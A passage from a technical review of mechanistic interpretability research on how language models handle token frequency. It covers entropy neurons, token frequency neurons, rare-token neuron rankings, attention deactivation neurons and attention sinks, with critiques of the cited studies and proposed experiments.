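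As expected, removing neuron 23.417's extra activation on repeated text raised the loss somewhat on tokens that the model had predicted well and lowered it by larger amounts on tokens that it had predicted badly. The neuron therefore helps a little when the model is right and does more damage when the model is wrong. Entropy neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small has the opposite effect, because it hedges against confident mistakes.

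Stolfo and colleagues suggest that different mechanisms balance the output at different levels, but they don't explain why the effect of 23.417 changes sign. The last row of the table above suggests one possible explanation. During a repetition, the model can copy the next token from earlier in the text, so it gives that token a high probability. If most of the remaining probability belongs to tokens that are more common than the copied one, suppressing common tokens widens the copied token's lead and lowers the entropy. The neuron can then push the logits the same way in both settings but have opposite effects on confidence.

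If this explanation is right, the neuron should lower the copied token's probability and raise the entropy when that token is very common, such as "the", and do the reverse when it is rare. Researchers could test this by grouping the repeated text according to how common the copied token is.

A push towards rare tokens might help during repetition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Niu and colleagues in which induction heads copied rare tokens less reliably than common ones, although copying requires the same steps for both. The paper does not connect this finding with token frequency neurons, and nobody seems to have tested whether 23.417 compensates for this. The loss results suggest that the neuron does not only help, since it also makes wrong predictions worse.

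Whatever the explanation, it's more accurate to say that neuron 23.417 shifts the logits away from common tokens, and then to measure how this affects confidence on each kind of text. Calling it a neuron that raises entropy or pushes the output towards the unigram distribution would be misleading, because whether it does either depends on the text.

### Results from GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B

Stolfo and colleagues also found final-layer neurons with a frequency-mediated share of about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1B, ablating these neurons changed the KL divergence about as much as ablating entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the entropy neurons had a much larger effect, so token frequency neurons may matter less in that model.

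A share of 0.6 may be closer to the maximum than it seems. According to the fit that Cho and colleagues report for GPT-2, the closest pattern a neuron can produce correlates at about 0.94 with the log of the average token probabilities. The part of the change at right angles to this log is then about a third as long as the whole change. The correction doesn't remove that part, so even an ideal token frequency neuron would keep some direct effect. We can't convert these lengths into an exact maximum for the share, because the loss doesn't depend on length alone.

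Another source of error is that GPT-2's training text was never released, so Stolfo and colleagues estimated the frequencies from a random sample of 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. This should be accurate for common tokens, but a token that occurs once in 100 million would appear only about five times in the sample, and its count could easily be off by half. Rare tokens have the same weight in the frequency direction as common ones, so such errors can affect the result. If the estimated direction had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, the correction would leave a change 31% as long as the original, even for a neuron that wrote exactly along the true direction.

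Some neurons in both models had strongly negative shares, which suggests that their effect through token frequency opposed their other effects. For example, suppose a neuron directly adds 1 to the logit of "the", but also shifts all logits away from common tokens, which lowers the logit of "the" by 0.8. Ablating the neuron lowers that logit by only 0.2, but after the correction the drop is 1. A search for high shares alone would miss this neuron, even though it writes strongly along the frequency direction.

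### Frequency in the output biases

A model can also store token frequency outside its neurons. The learned offset b in GPT-2's final LayerNorm is a natural place for it. The offset adds the same term, W_U b, to the logits on every text, and token frequency doesn't depend on the text either.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2 does use the offset this way. In GPT-2 Small, the offset's contribution to each token's logit had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. When they removed the offset, the models gave common tokens less probability and rare tokens more, averaged over 5,000 sequences.

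The table shows the KL divergence between this average prediction and the corpus frequencies, along with the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), which they measured separately. These divergences aren't comparable with those of Stolfo and colleagues, who compare each individual prediction with the corpus frequencies.

| Model | KL divergence with the offset | KL divergence without the offset | Perplexity with the offset | Perplexity without the offset |
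|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the offset, while the two largest models barely need it. All four match the corpus equally well when intact, so the larger models must encode most of the frequency information elsewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues do not explain why the offset matters less in larger models.

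The offset also changes with further training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on abstracts of machine-learning papers raised the offset's rank correlation with token frequency in the abstracts from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. Anyone studying a fine-tuned model should therefore check which text the token counts come from, because the original training corpus may no longer be the best reference.

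Weakening the offset made generated text more varied. In GPT-2 Large, halving it raised a measure of diversity from 0.47 to 0.50, while perplexity rose only from 12.7 to 12.9. In GPT-2 Small, reducing it to 60% raised perplexity from 19.4 to 24.1 and made the text much less like human writing by an automatic measure. Kobayashi and colleagues think weakening this general preference for common words harms the larger models less because they predict rare words more accurately from context.

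The offset may also explain why entropy neurons change the KL divergence so much in GPT-2 Small. The model adds the offset after dividing by the LayerNorm scale s, so

logits = (contribution from the context) / s + W_U b

When an entropy neuron increases s, the contribution from the context shrinks but the offset stays the same. The output therefore moves towards softmax(W_U b) rather than a uniform distribution. In GPT-2 Small, softmax(W_U b) follows token frequency fairly closely.

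Suppose the offset contributes exactly the log frequencies of the three tokens above and the context adds 3 to the logit of the rarest token. The output probabilities are 0.24, 0.07 and 0.69. Doubling the scale reduces the context's contribution to 1.5, and the probabilities become 0.52, 0.15 and 0.33. The KL divergence falls from 0.77 to 0.15, even though the entropy neuron has written nothing along the frequency direction. The most likely token also changes, which would be rare in practice because a single neuron seldom changes the scale this much.

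Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. A researcher could subtract W_U b from GPT-2 Small's logits both before and after ablating an entropy neuron and check whether the neuron's effect on the divergence shrinks. The explanation can't apply to LLaMA 2 because its RMSNorm has no offset.

### Frequency in larger and newer models

Many newer models have no offset in their final normalisation, so they need another way to favour common tokens by default. Macocco and colleagues found a likely candidate, which they call outlier dimensions. These are entries of the vector passed to the unembedding, not neurons in the MLP block. An entry counts as an outlier if its median size over all the test passages is within the top 1% of all values in that layer. The eight models they examined, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions.

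Setting these few entries to zero in Llama 3 8B lowered its next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 8,034 to 12,030. Zeroing the same number of random entries changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in any model. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia 12B's top prediction was " the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

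Five of the eight models (Pythia 12B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Qwen 14B) clearly showed this pattern, which indicates that their outlier dimensions have a built-in preference for common tokens. In OPT 13B and Gemma 9B, zeroing the outlier dimensions hardly affected accuracy. In Stable LM 12B, it lowered accuracy considerably but reduced the variety of predictions instead of increasing it.

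The outlier dimensions behave much like a constant offset. In Pythia 12B, they add about 5 to the logit of " the" even when the model predicts " States". The other dimensions have to outweigh this contribution for the model to predict a rarer word. In contrast, the activation of a token frequency neuron such as 23.417 depends on the text, so the neuron can strengthen or weaken the bias towards common tokens from one token to the next.

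The preference for common tokens appears early in training. After 500 steps, Pythia 12B had only one outlier dimension but already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often. The number of outlier dimensions rose sharply around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, which is also when removing them began to have a noticeable effect. Cho and colleagues likewise found that the unembedding captures corpus frequencies very early, before the model's parameters have clearly started to converge.

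These outlier dimensions may be connected with token frequency neurons, since the final MLP block writes strongly to many of the dimensions. In Pythia 12B, 25 of the 43 largest entries in the second most important output direction of the final MLP's weight matrix were in outlier dimensions. Macocco and colleagues mention the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found, but leave to future work the question of whether the neurons and the dimensions belong to one mechanism. A first step would be to measure how much of each token frequency neuron's effect on the logits passes through the outlier dimensions.

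### Final-layer pushes towards common words

Two studies of GPT-2 describe a push towards common words in the final layer without using the frequency-direction test. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) gave GPT-2 Small prompts asking for a country's capital, and the probability of the right answer dropped in the last layers. Most attention heads in the final layer attended to the first position and added common tokens such as "and" and "a", while the MLP block moved the residual stream towards the frequency-weighted average of all token vectors. Suppressing both effects raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.5% to 25.9%.

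In this case a push towards common tokens lowers confidence, whereas 23.417 lowers confidence on ordinary text by pushing towards rare ones. The results are compatible because the name of a capital is much rarer than "a" or "and", so a push towards common words takes probability away from the name. Lv and colleagues see the final layer as a guard against overconfidence. But they measure the probability of the correct answer, so we can't tell from the gain what would happen to the loss when the model is confident in a wrong answer. They also analyse the MLP block as a whole, so they don't identify the neurons responsible.

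*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, identifies five neurons in GPT-2 Small's final layer whose output weights favour function words and punctuation, such as "the", "in" and the comma. Setting all five to zero raised the overall perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.2%. The effect varied with the activity of seven other neurons that are usually active. Perplexity rose by 2.4% on tokens where few of those seven were active and fell by 0.4% where most of them were.

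Two of the five, 11.2123 and 11.2910, are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues selected, which makes it doubtful that they work mainly by promoting function words. They write almost entirely into the null space, and even a neuron with a tiny effect on every logit has some tokens at the top of its list. If most of their effect vanished with the LayerNorm scale frozen, we could learn little about what they do from the list of function words. The other three could be token frequency neurons, or they could only promote a handful of common words. Measuring their frequency-mediated share would help to distinguish these possibilities.

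None of this work replicates the original test. Follow-up studies such as the one by Tighidet and colleagues focus on entropy neurons, and later studies of rare tokens select neurons by how much they affect the loss. The published evidence for neurons with a large frequency-mediated share therefore still comes from three models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. The results on outlier dimensions make it plausible that larger models also adjust for token frequency near the output, but they don't show that individual neurons do this.

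## Ranking neurons by their effect on rare tokens

The searches for entropy neurons and token frequency neurons start from a mechanism, but a researcher can also start from tokens that models predict badly and look for the neurons that affect them most. Rare tokens are a natural choice because training provides few examples of them. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that, over 200 billion training tokens, the rarest tokens receive about a millionth as much gradient signal as the most common ones.

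Liu and colleagues looked for such neurons in *Emergent Specialization* (May 2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (September 2025), and Liu did so in the companion paper *No Clustering, No Routing*. The three papers share methods and some results, so they aren't independent replications.

### The ranking procedure

In the September paper, Liu and colleagues sampled 25,088 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text. They excluded extremely rare tokens, those below the "elbow" where the frequency curve bends sharply, because these behaved inconsistently. Of the remaining tokens, they classed those below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare and the others as common. They then ranked the final-layer neurons by the average absolute change in loss on the rare tokens after mean-ablating each neuron.

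The paper doesn't state how many of the 25,088 tokens are rare. If the percentiles refer to vocabulary entries and each token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the rarest 15% of a 50,000-token vocabulary would make up about 1.4% of ordinary text, or about 350 of the 25,088 tokens. With so few tokens, a few large changes could move a neuron up the ranking. A fair comparison between rare and common tokens needs equal numbers of each.

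The papers also define "rare" differently. The May paper uses the less frequent half of tokens and keeps only correctly spelled English words. This removes word fragments, which can be rare but easy to predict, such as the second half of an unusual name. Liu also gives the 50th percentile as the cutoff in the methods, but the appendix defines rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in OpenWebText and common ones as those with more than 10,000. The September paper gives no count for the elbow, so it might exclude many tokens with fewer than 100 occurrences. Liu and colleagues report that the qualitative patterns hold at several percentile thresholds but don't show those results.

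### Three regimes of influence

When Liu and colleagues plotted each neuron's influence against its rank, with both on logarithmic scales, the neurons in the middle fell roughly on a straight line:

log(change in loss) ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

This is a power law, and κ determines how fast influence falls. For common tokens, Liu estimates κ at 1.84, so influence falls by a factor of about 3.6 each time the rank doubles.

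For rare tokens, about 1% of neurons had more influence than the power law predicts. Liu and colleagues call this group the plateau. Most neurons, at the other end of the ranking, had much less influence than predicted. In the May paper's results for Pythia 410M, 1.7% of the layer's 4,096 neurons (roughly 70) were in the plateau, about 11% (roughly 450) in the power-law regime and 87.4% (roughly 3,580) in the rapid-decay regime.

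The word "plateau" is a little misleading, because influence still falls with rank among these neurons, at about the same rate as in the power-law regime but from a higher level. Liu and colleagues measure the gap as the logarithm of the observed influence minus the value on the fitted line. A gap of 0.5 in natural-log units means a neuron has 1.65 times the predicted influence. They found gaps above 0.5 only among the top 15 to 20 neurons, so the size of the plateau depends on where the researcher draws its boundary.

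Liu and colleagues found no plateau for common tokens in GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL or in Pythia 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B. They take this contrast as their main evidence that the plateau neurons specialise in rare tokens, and call them rare-token neurons.

### Co-activation and clustering

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the plateau neurons act together. They recorded the neurons' activations on many tokens and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The effective dimension is the number of directions needed to cover 95% of the variance, and it is lower if some neurons rise and fall together.

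They also built a network of the plateau neurons, in which the strength of each link is the mutual information between the two neurons' activations. They then used an algorithm to divide the network into communities. Modularity measures how much stronger the links within communities are than expected by chance. The table gives both results from the September paper, with the effective dimension divided by the number of neurons.

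| Model | Effective dimension, plateau | Effective dimension, random | Modularity, plateau | Modularity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

In Pythia 2.8B, covering 95% of the variance in activations would take about 72 directions for 100 plateau neurons, compared with 89 for random neurons. This suggests some coordination, but unequal variances could produce a similar result. For example, if 20 of 100 independent neurons had an activation variance of 10 and the rest had a variance of 1, 86 directions would cover 95% of the variance. If the variances were equal, it would take 95. Mean ablation tends to rank neurons higher when their activations vary a lot, so the plateau may well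 contain neurons with unusually large variances. Rescaling every neuron's activation to the same variance before the analysis would remove this problem.

The modularity results are harder to interpret. The plateau neurons had higher modularity than random neurons in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia 2.8B. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the neurons are spatially distributed and don't form clusters, which the results hardly support. The paper's text also attributes the first two rows of modularity values to Pythia 70M and 410M, although its table lists them under 1B and 1.4B.

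A conference abstract of the same work by Liu and colleagues reports much lower values, 0.05 to 0.11 for plateau neurons and 0.04 to 0.09 for controls. These match the values in the companion paper, where Liu linked neurons by the correlation between their activations. This difference in how neurons were linked may explain why the values differ.

A more basic problem is that the network in the September paper contains only plateau neurons. Its modularity can therefore show whether the group splits into smaller communities, but not whether the whole group forms a module within the layer. If all the plateau neurons had equally strong links to one another, they would form one tight module, yet the modularity would be about zero. Testing for such a module requires a network that also includes other neurons. "Spatially distributed" is also an odd term, since neurons in an MLP layer have no meaningful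 positions. We could reorder them, along with their weights, without changing the model.

### Attention routing

Liu and colleagues looked for attention heads that pass information to the plateau neurons when a rare token is involved, as some might if the model had a dedicated route for rare tokens. In the layers they examined, those before the final MLP block, attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when attention is even and approaches one when one position receives nearly all of it, was 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones.

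They then ablated attention heads and measured the change in the plateau neurons' activations. Liu reports that in GPT-2 XL, removing the most influential head lowered these activations by 8.2%, removing a random head by 7.4%, and removing all the heads in a layer by 45.3%. The results for Pythia 410M were similar.

No single head seems to control the plateau neurons, which is evidence against the simplest kind of routing. But removing every head in a layer would probably disrupt most final-layer neurons, and Liu does not report how much the same ablations affected neurons outside the plateau. A small group of heads could also control the plateau neurons together, so removing one head at a time might have little effect.

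### Heavy-tailed weights

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of specialisation in the weights. They computed the matrix of pairwise products of a group of neurons' weight vectors and examined its eigenvalues, which show how unevenly the weights spread over different directions. Eigenvalues far larger than the rest form a heavy tail, which the theory they rely on, Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization, links to successful learning and specialisation.

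The Hill exponent measures the tail:

α = 1 / (average of log(λ_i / λ_k))

where λ_i are the k largest eigenvalues and λ_k is the smallest of these. A lower α means a heavier tail. In GPT-2 XL, Liu and colleagues found an exponent of 1.68 for neurons that suppress rare tokens and 9.33 for random neurons. The typical eigenvalue in the tail is then about 81% above the threshold λ_k for the first group and 11% above it for the second.

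In all five models in the May paper, the exponents were lower for the selected neurons than for random ones. But only three of the ten selected groups had exponents below 2, the level the paper describes as typical of a heavy tail, and all three were in GPT-2. The result also doesn't show what the neurons specialise in. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have output weight vectors with large norms that all lie in a small null space, so if the analysis used output weights, a few entropy neurons alone could create several large eigenvalues.

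### How the groups form during training

The May paper follows the ranking through saved checkpoints of Pythia. Early in training, the power law described the most influential neurons well, and there was no plateau. Later, roughly the top four neurons rose above the power-law line, and near the end, about the top 20 did. The rapid-decay regime also became more distinct. After an initial period, the selected neurons had consistently lower Hill exponents than random neurons, though the values fluctuated.

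These results suggest that a few neurons gradually gain a disproportionate influence on rare tokens. They don't show whether the same neurons stay at the top, because each checkpoint has its own ranking. A researcher could find out by tracing the effect of each final plateau neuron back through training.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a possible second-order phase transition, an abrupt change of the kind physicists study in magnets and other materials, because the slope of the influence curve changes suddenly where the power law gives way to rapid decay. But this boundary is a point in a ranking of neurons, whereas a physical transition occurs as a quantity such as temperature changes. A bend in a curve with a few thousand points could also be steep without being a true discontinuity. The case would be stronger if the change became sharper in larger models.

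### Changes between the two versions

| Topic | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Less frequent half, English words only | Below the 15th percentile, without the extremely rare tokens |
| Ranking for common tokens | Not reported | No plateau |
| Direction of the effect | Separate boosting and suppressing groups | One group, with no signed results |
| Relation to other neurons | Plateau neurons avoid activating with others | No claim of avoidance |
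| Formation | Results from checkpoints and a possible phase transition | Gradual formation, without checkpoint results |
| Comparison with the brain | Resembles separate memory systems | One shared system with specialised parameters |

The September paper was right to drop the claim of avoidance. In the May data, the correlations between selected and random neurons ranged from about −0.004 to 0.006. Unrelated neurons would produce correlations this close to zero, whereas avoidance would produce clearly negative ones. Even within the selected groups, the average correlation was at most 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large both groups had slightly lower correlations than random neurons.

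The ranking for common tokens is the most useful addition, because without it the plateau could be a feature of any token ranking. The September paper also claims that specialisation grows with model size, but the evidence for this is thin. The gap in effective dimension between plateau and random neurons widens from 0.09 in Pythia 1B to 0.17 in Pythia 2.8B, but in the May results for GPT-2, the gap for boosting neurons was 8 percentage points in Small, 3 in Large and 6 in XL.

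### Why a high rank doesn't establish specialisation

Neither paper separates neurons that specialise in rare tokens from neurons that affect predictions generally. The May paper divides the neurons into boosting and suppressing groups but doesn't explain how they were assigned, and the ranking can't show which group a neuron belongs to because it ignores sign. The conference abstract describes the measure as a loss "increase", but the formula in both full papers also counts decreases.

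Entropy neurons could rank high because rare tokens usually have a high loss. Suppose a neuron changes the LayerNorm scale so that all logits grow by a small fraction ε. Differentiating the softmax shows that, apart from the effect of any constant offset, the loss on a token changes by about

ε × (loss − entropy)

Suppose the entropy is 3 and all logits grow by 1%. The loss on a common next token then falls from 2 to 1.99, while the loss on a rare one rises from 9 to 9.06. The same change in scale therefore changes the rare token's loss six times as much, even though the neuron doesn't respond to rarity.

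Token frequency neurons could also rank high. Most of the probability usually goes to common tokens, and rare tokens are far from them along the frequency direction. A shift along this direction therefore changes the loss on a rare token more than on a typical common one.

These neurons could account for part of the plateau, and possibly for why common tokens don't show one. They probably can't account for all of it if the plateau contains 1% of the layer. In GPT-2 Small, for example, 1% of the final layer would be 31 neurons, but Stolfo and colleagues selected only six entropy neurons. A few such neurons could still make up much of a plateau of 15 to 20 neurons. Liu and colleagues don't report the tests that hold the LayerNorm scale or the frequency direction fixed, so we can't tell how many plateau neurons belong to either class.

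*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives another reason for caution, because it shows that a search can find different structures for rare and common tokens even when the model processes both in the same way. The study extracted 75 circuits, sets of connections between model components, from five Pythia models that were copying tokens from different frequency bands. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but connections found for one band also worked for the others. In the models larger than 70M parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study didn't examine individual neurons, so it doesn't contradict the ranking results.

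### A signed test with matched tokens

A better test would match each rare token with a common one that has a similar loss, in a context where the model's prediction has a similar entropy. Liu matched rare and common tokens by length, part of speech and position in the sentence, but not by loss. Common tokens with a high loss are unusual, so the test would require much more text than 25,088 tokens.

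The researcher would then raise each neuron's activation by a fixed amount, such as one standard deviation, and record whether the loss rises or falls. Unlike mean ablation, a fixed increase moves every activation in the same direction, so the sign of the change in loss is easy to interpret. Repeating the measurement with the LayerNorm scale frozen, and again with the logits restored along the frequency direction, would help separate the possible explanations.

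| Type of neuron | Higher activation on badly predicted rare tokens | Matched common tokens | Control that removes most of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neuron that enlarges the scale | Lowers the loss | Similar effect | Frozen LayerNorm scale |
| Token frequency neuron that favours rare tokens | Lowers the loss | Weaker or opposite effect | Restored frequency direction |
| Neuron that promotes a few rare words | Lowers the loss on those words | Little effect | Neither |
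| Neuron that suppresses a few rare words | Raises the loss on those words | Little effect | Neither |

Loss alone is still not enough, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A neuron that promotes rare tokens everywhere lowers the loss when a rare token follows but usually raises it when a common one does. The researcher should also record the total probability of all rare tokens at every position. If a plateau still appeared on fresh text for rare tokens but not for the matched common ones, and remained under both controls, that would be much better evidence that some neurons specialise in rare tokens.

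## Finding neurons that switch attention heads off

Entropy neurons, token frequency neurons and rare-token neurons are easiest to study in the final layer, where their output directly affects the prediction. Attention deactivation neurons act on a later attention head, so researchers look for them in earlier layers and compare their output weights with the head's query and key matrices rather than with the unembedding.

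### How attention to BOS silences a head

Suppose a head can attend to BOS and two content tokens, and a neuron raises the BOS score by 4.

| Position | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0.212 | 4 | 0.936 |
| First content token | 1 | 0.576 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Second content token | 0 | 0.212 | 0 | 0.017 |

The two content tokens receive 79% of the attention before the change and 6% after. The first still gets 2.7 times as much as the second, because the neuron didn't change their scores. If the BOS value vector is zero, the head's output keeps its direction but shrinks to about 8% of its original length.

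In practice, the BOS value is small but not zero. For the median head in GPT-2 Medium, the BOS output is 19.4 times smaller than the output for other tokens. If the same were true in the example, and the BOS output were perpendicular to the content, the head's total output would shrink to about 10% instead of 8%, and more than a third of its squared length would come from BOS. That part carries no information about the text, because BOS comes first and can attend only to itself, so its value is the same in every prompt.

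If a head had an unusually large BOS value, moving its attention to BOS would replace its output with a constant vector that might be just as long. The length of a head's BOS output is therefore worth checking before treating attention to BOS as an off state.

### Scoring neurons against the BOS key

Gurnee and colleagues score each pair of a neuron and a head by how far the neuron's output weights w move the head's query towards the BOS key:

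h = wᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS

where W_Q is the head's query matrix, k_BOS is its key for BOS, and w has length 1. If h is positive, activating the neuron raises the head's score for BOS. The BOS key in GPT-2 is the same for every prompt, so a researcher needs only the weights and a single run of the model on BOS.

How far the score moves also depends on how strongly the neuron writes:

change in BOS score ≈ n ‖w‖ h / (s √d_h)

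Here n is the activation, s is the LayerNorm scale before the attention block, and d_h is the head's dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 Medium. With an activation of 4, an output norm of 2, h = 4 and s = 1, the BOS score rises by 4, as in the example. With s = 4, it rises by only 1. A neuron with a high h may have little effect if its output norm is small or its activation is usually low.

Some neurons will have a high h by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the scores with those of random unit vectors. For a random vector, h averages zero and has a standard deviation of ‖W_Qᵀ k_BOS‖/√d, where d is the number of entries in the residual stream. In GPT-2 Medium, this standard deviation is 1/32 of the highest score possible for the head. The model has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a later head. If all the output weights were random, the highest-scoring pair would be a little over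 five standard deviations above zero, so a score well above that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

However, random vectors are a fairly lenient baseline, because real output weights and keys are often concentrated in the same few entries of the residual stream. This can produce a high h even if the neuron has no effect on the head. A stricter comparison would use heads that come before the neuron and can't receive its output. If the neuron scores as highly with those heads, its score is weak evidence that it controls a later head.

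The score also leaves out the other keys, although attention weights depend only on differences between attention scores. If the neuron in the example raised the BOS attention score by 4 but also raised both content scores by 3, the content tokens would still receive 58% of the attention. Replacing k_BOS in the formula with k_BOS minus the average content key would correct for this.

### Neuron 4.3594 and five other pairs

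Neuron 4.3594 had the highest score of any layer 4 neuron for head 0 in layer 5. Gurnee and colleagues tested this pair by path ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution from the input of that head alone. Removing a positive activation lowered the head's attention to BOS and increased the norm of its output, so the neuron makes the head write less when it is active. The table adds their five other pairs, which include both deactivation and activation neurons.

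| Neuron | Head |
|---|---|
| 4.3594 | Head 0 in layer 5 |
| 14.411 | Head 8 in layer 15 |
| 14.2335 | Head 8 in layer 15 |
| 14.1625 | Head 8 in layer 15 |
| 19.2509 | Head 4 in layer 20 |
| 20.2114 | Head 7 in layer 22 |

An activation neuron has a negative h. It lowers the BOS score, so the head attends more to content. In the example, lowering the BOS score from 4 back to 0 would restore the head's full output. GPT-2's neurons can write strongly in only one direction, so a single neuron can't both raise and lower the BOS score by much.

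Three of the six neurons act on the same head, so a researcher should ablate them together as well as separately. If they push in opposite directions, the effect of one may depend on how active the others are.

All six pairs come from one GPT-2 Medium model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't report any effect on the loss. Their results show that a neuron can control how much a head writes, but not that this improves the model's predictions.

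Zeroing the head wouldn't answer that question, because zeroing a head that already attends almost entirely to BOS should change little. Ablating a deactivation neuron instead switches the head on where it would normally be off. Any harm then comes from what the head adds, which could be irrelevant or misleading.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) describe a head that would suit such a test. Head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA 2 7B attends mainly to BOS on Wikipedia text, but to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero substantially raised the loss on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia text. They call a head dormant where it contributes little and active where it contributes a lot, and they found similar switching in many other heads.

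They didn't look for the neurons that cause the switch. A researcher could score every neuron in layers 0 to 15 against this head and keep those whose activations differ between prose and code. The method would need two changes for LLaMA 2. The model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, so h varies with the distance from BOS and would have to be averaged over distances. Its gated neurons can also have large negative activations, so the sign of h alone doesn't show whether a neuron switches the head on or off.

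### What draws attention to the first token

An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention despite having little meaning. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) traces the concept to 2023 work by Xiao and colleagues on models that process long streams of text. Such models can attend only to a moving window of recent tokens, and Xiao and colleagues noticed that performance dropped abruptly once the first tokens left the window.

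Cancedda studied how LLaMA 2 creates its sink. He defined the "dark" subspace as the 5% of residual-stream directions that have the weakest effect on the unembedding's output. In LLaMA 2 7B, this subspace contains about 205 directions, compared with the 40 that Stolfo and colleagues used as the effective null space for entropy neurons.

In LLaMA 2 13B, the MLP block in layer 3 writes a vector with a very large norm at the BOS position, almost entirely in dark directions. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it, and until then, heads that need a sink attend to it. The block in layer 1 does the same in the 7B model, and the blocks in layers 2 and 8 do it together in the 70B model.

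Cancedda tested the role of the dark directions on 405 prompts containing 13,268 tokens. When he filtered the output of the layer 3 block in the 13B model, the loss stayed high until he restored the darkest 5% of directions. He then swapped the filtered-out parts of the residual stream between prompts at the same position. This leaves BOS unchanged, because its vector is the same in every prompt. The loss no longer fell sharply when he restored the dark directions. When he filtered only the BOS vector, restoring them made the loss fall sharply again, so the dark directions matter mainly because they maintain the sink at BOS.

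The model still worked fairly well with many directions removed, as long as the sink was preserved. Removing 25% of the directions after layer 12, but keeping the dark ones, raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. Filters that weakened the sink in early layers often made the model repeat itself. Cancedda suggests that heads may copy too much from earlier tokens when they can't attend to a sink.

The exchange experiment also provides some evidence about deactivation neurons, although Cancedda didn't study them. If neurons controlled many heads by writing into dark directions at the current position, exchanging the dark parts between prompts would switch heads on and off in the wrong places. The exchange caused no sharp rise in loss, so any such signals in LLaMA 2 13B probably lie mostly outside the dark directions or have little effect on the loss.

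GPT-2 creates its sink differently. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model. This model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the first MLP block turns the vector for position one into one with a few very large entries. The key matrix then maps these entries to a key that aligns with the head's query bias, a constant the head adds to every query. Every later position therefore gives the first position a high score, whatever the text.

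They tested each step on 300 passages of 40 tokens, taken equally from natural language, mathematics and code. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first position, across the heads in eight of the 12 layers.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
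| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All MLP blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| Three key-matrix columns for the large entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

Removing the first position vector almost eliminates the sink, but removing the first token's embedding does not, so the sink depends on position, not on which token comes first. Heads in GPT-2 can still use the first position as a sink when a prompt starts with an ordinary word instead of BOS. That position's value vector then differs between prompts, so the researcher has to check that it is still small.

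The query bias also affects how we should interpret h, because it gives many heads a strong pull towards the first position before any neuron acts. Neurons then add to or subtract from this default. Activation neurons may therefore matter as much as deactivation neurons in GPT-2, since a head that is off by default needs something to switch it on.

Other neurons may help to build the sink itself. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that activate on BOS, and these could help create a key that attracts attention. A neuron such as 4.3594 acts at later positions to direct a head towards it. This explanation fits the results from LLaMA 2 and GPT-2, but testing it would require ablating the BOS neurons and measuring how the sink changes.

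Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks without query biases, learned position vectors or the other parts of this circuit. LLaMA 2, for example, uses rotary position embeddings. A head's default state can therefore have different causes in different model families, even though the formula for h is much the same.

### Why models need a sink

The most common explanation is that a head often has nothing useful to contribute, but its attention weights must still sum to one. Before the term "attention sink" existed, *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found heads in the language model BERT that attend to a separator token when their usual function doesn't apply. In one head, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Changing the amount of attention on the separator had little effect on BERT's output. *Function Induction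 and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a mechanism for an arithmetic task, where many heads attend to BOS, mostly at positions that don't matter for the task.

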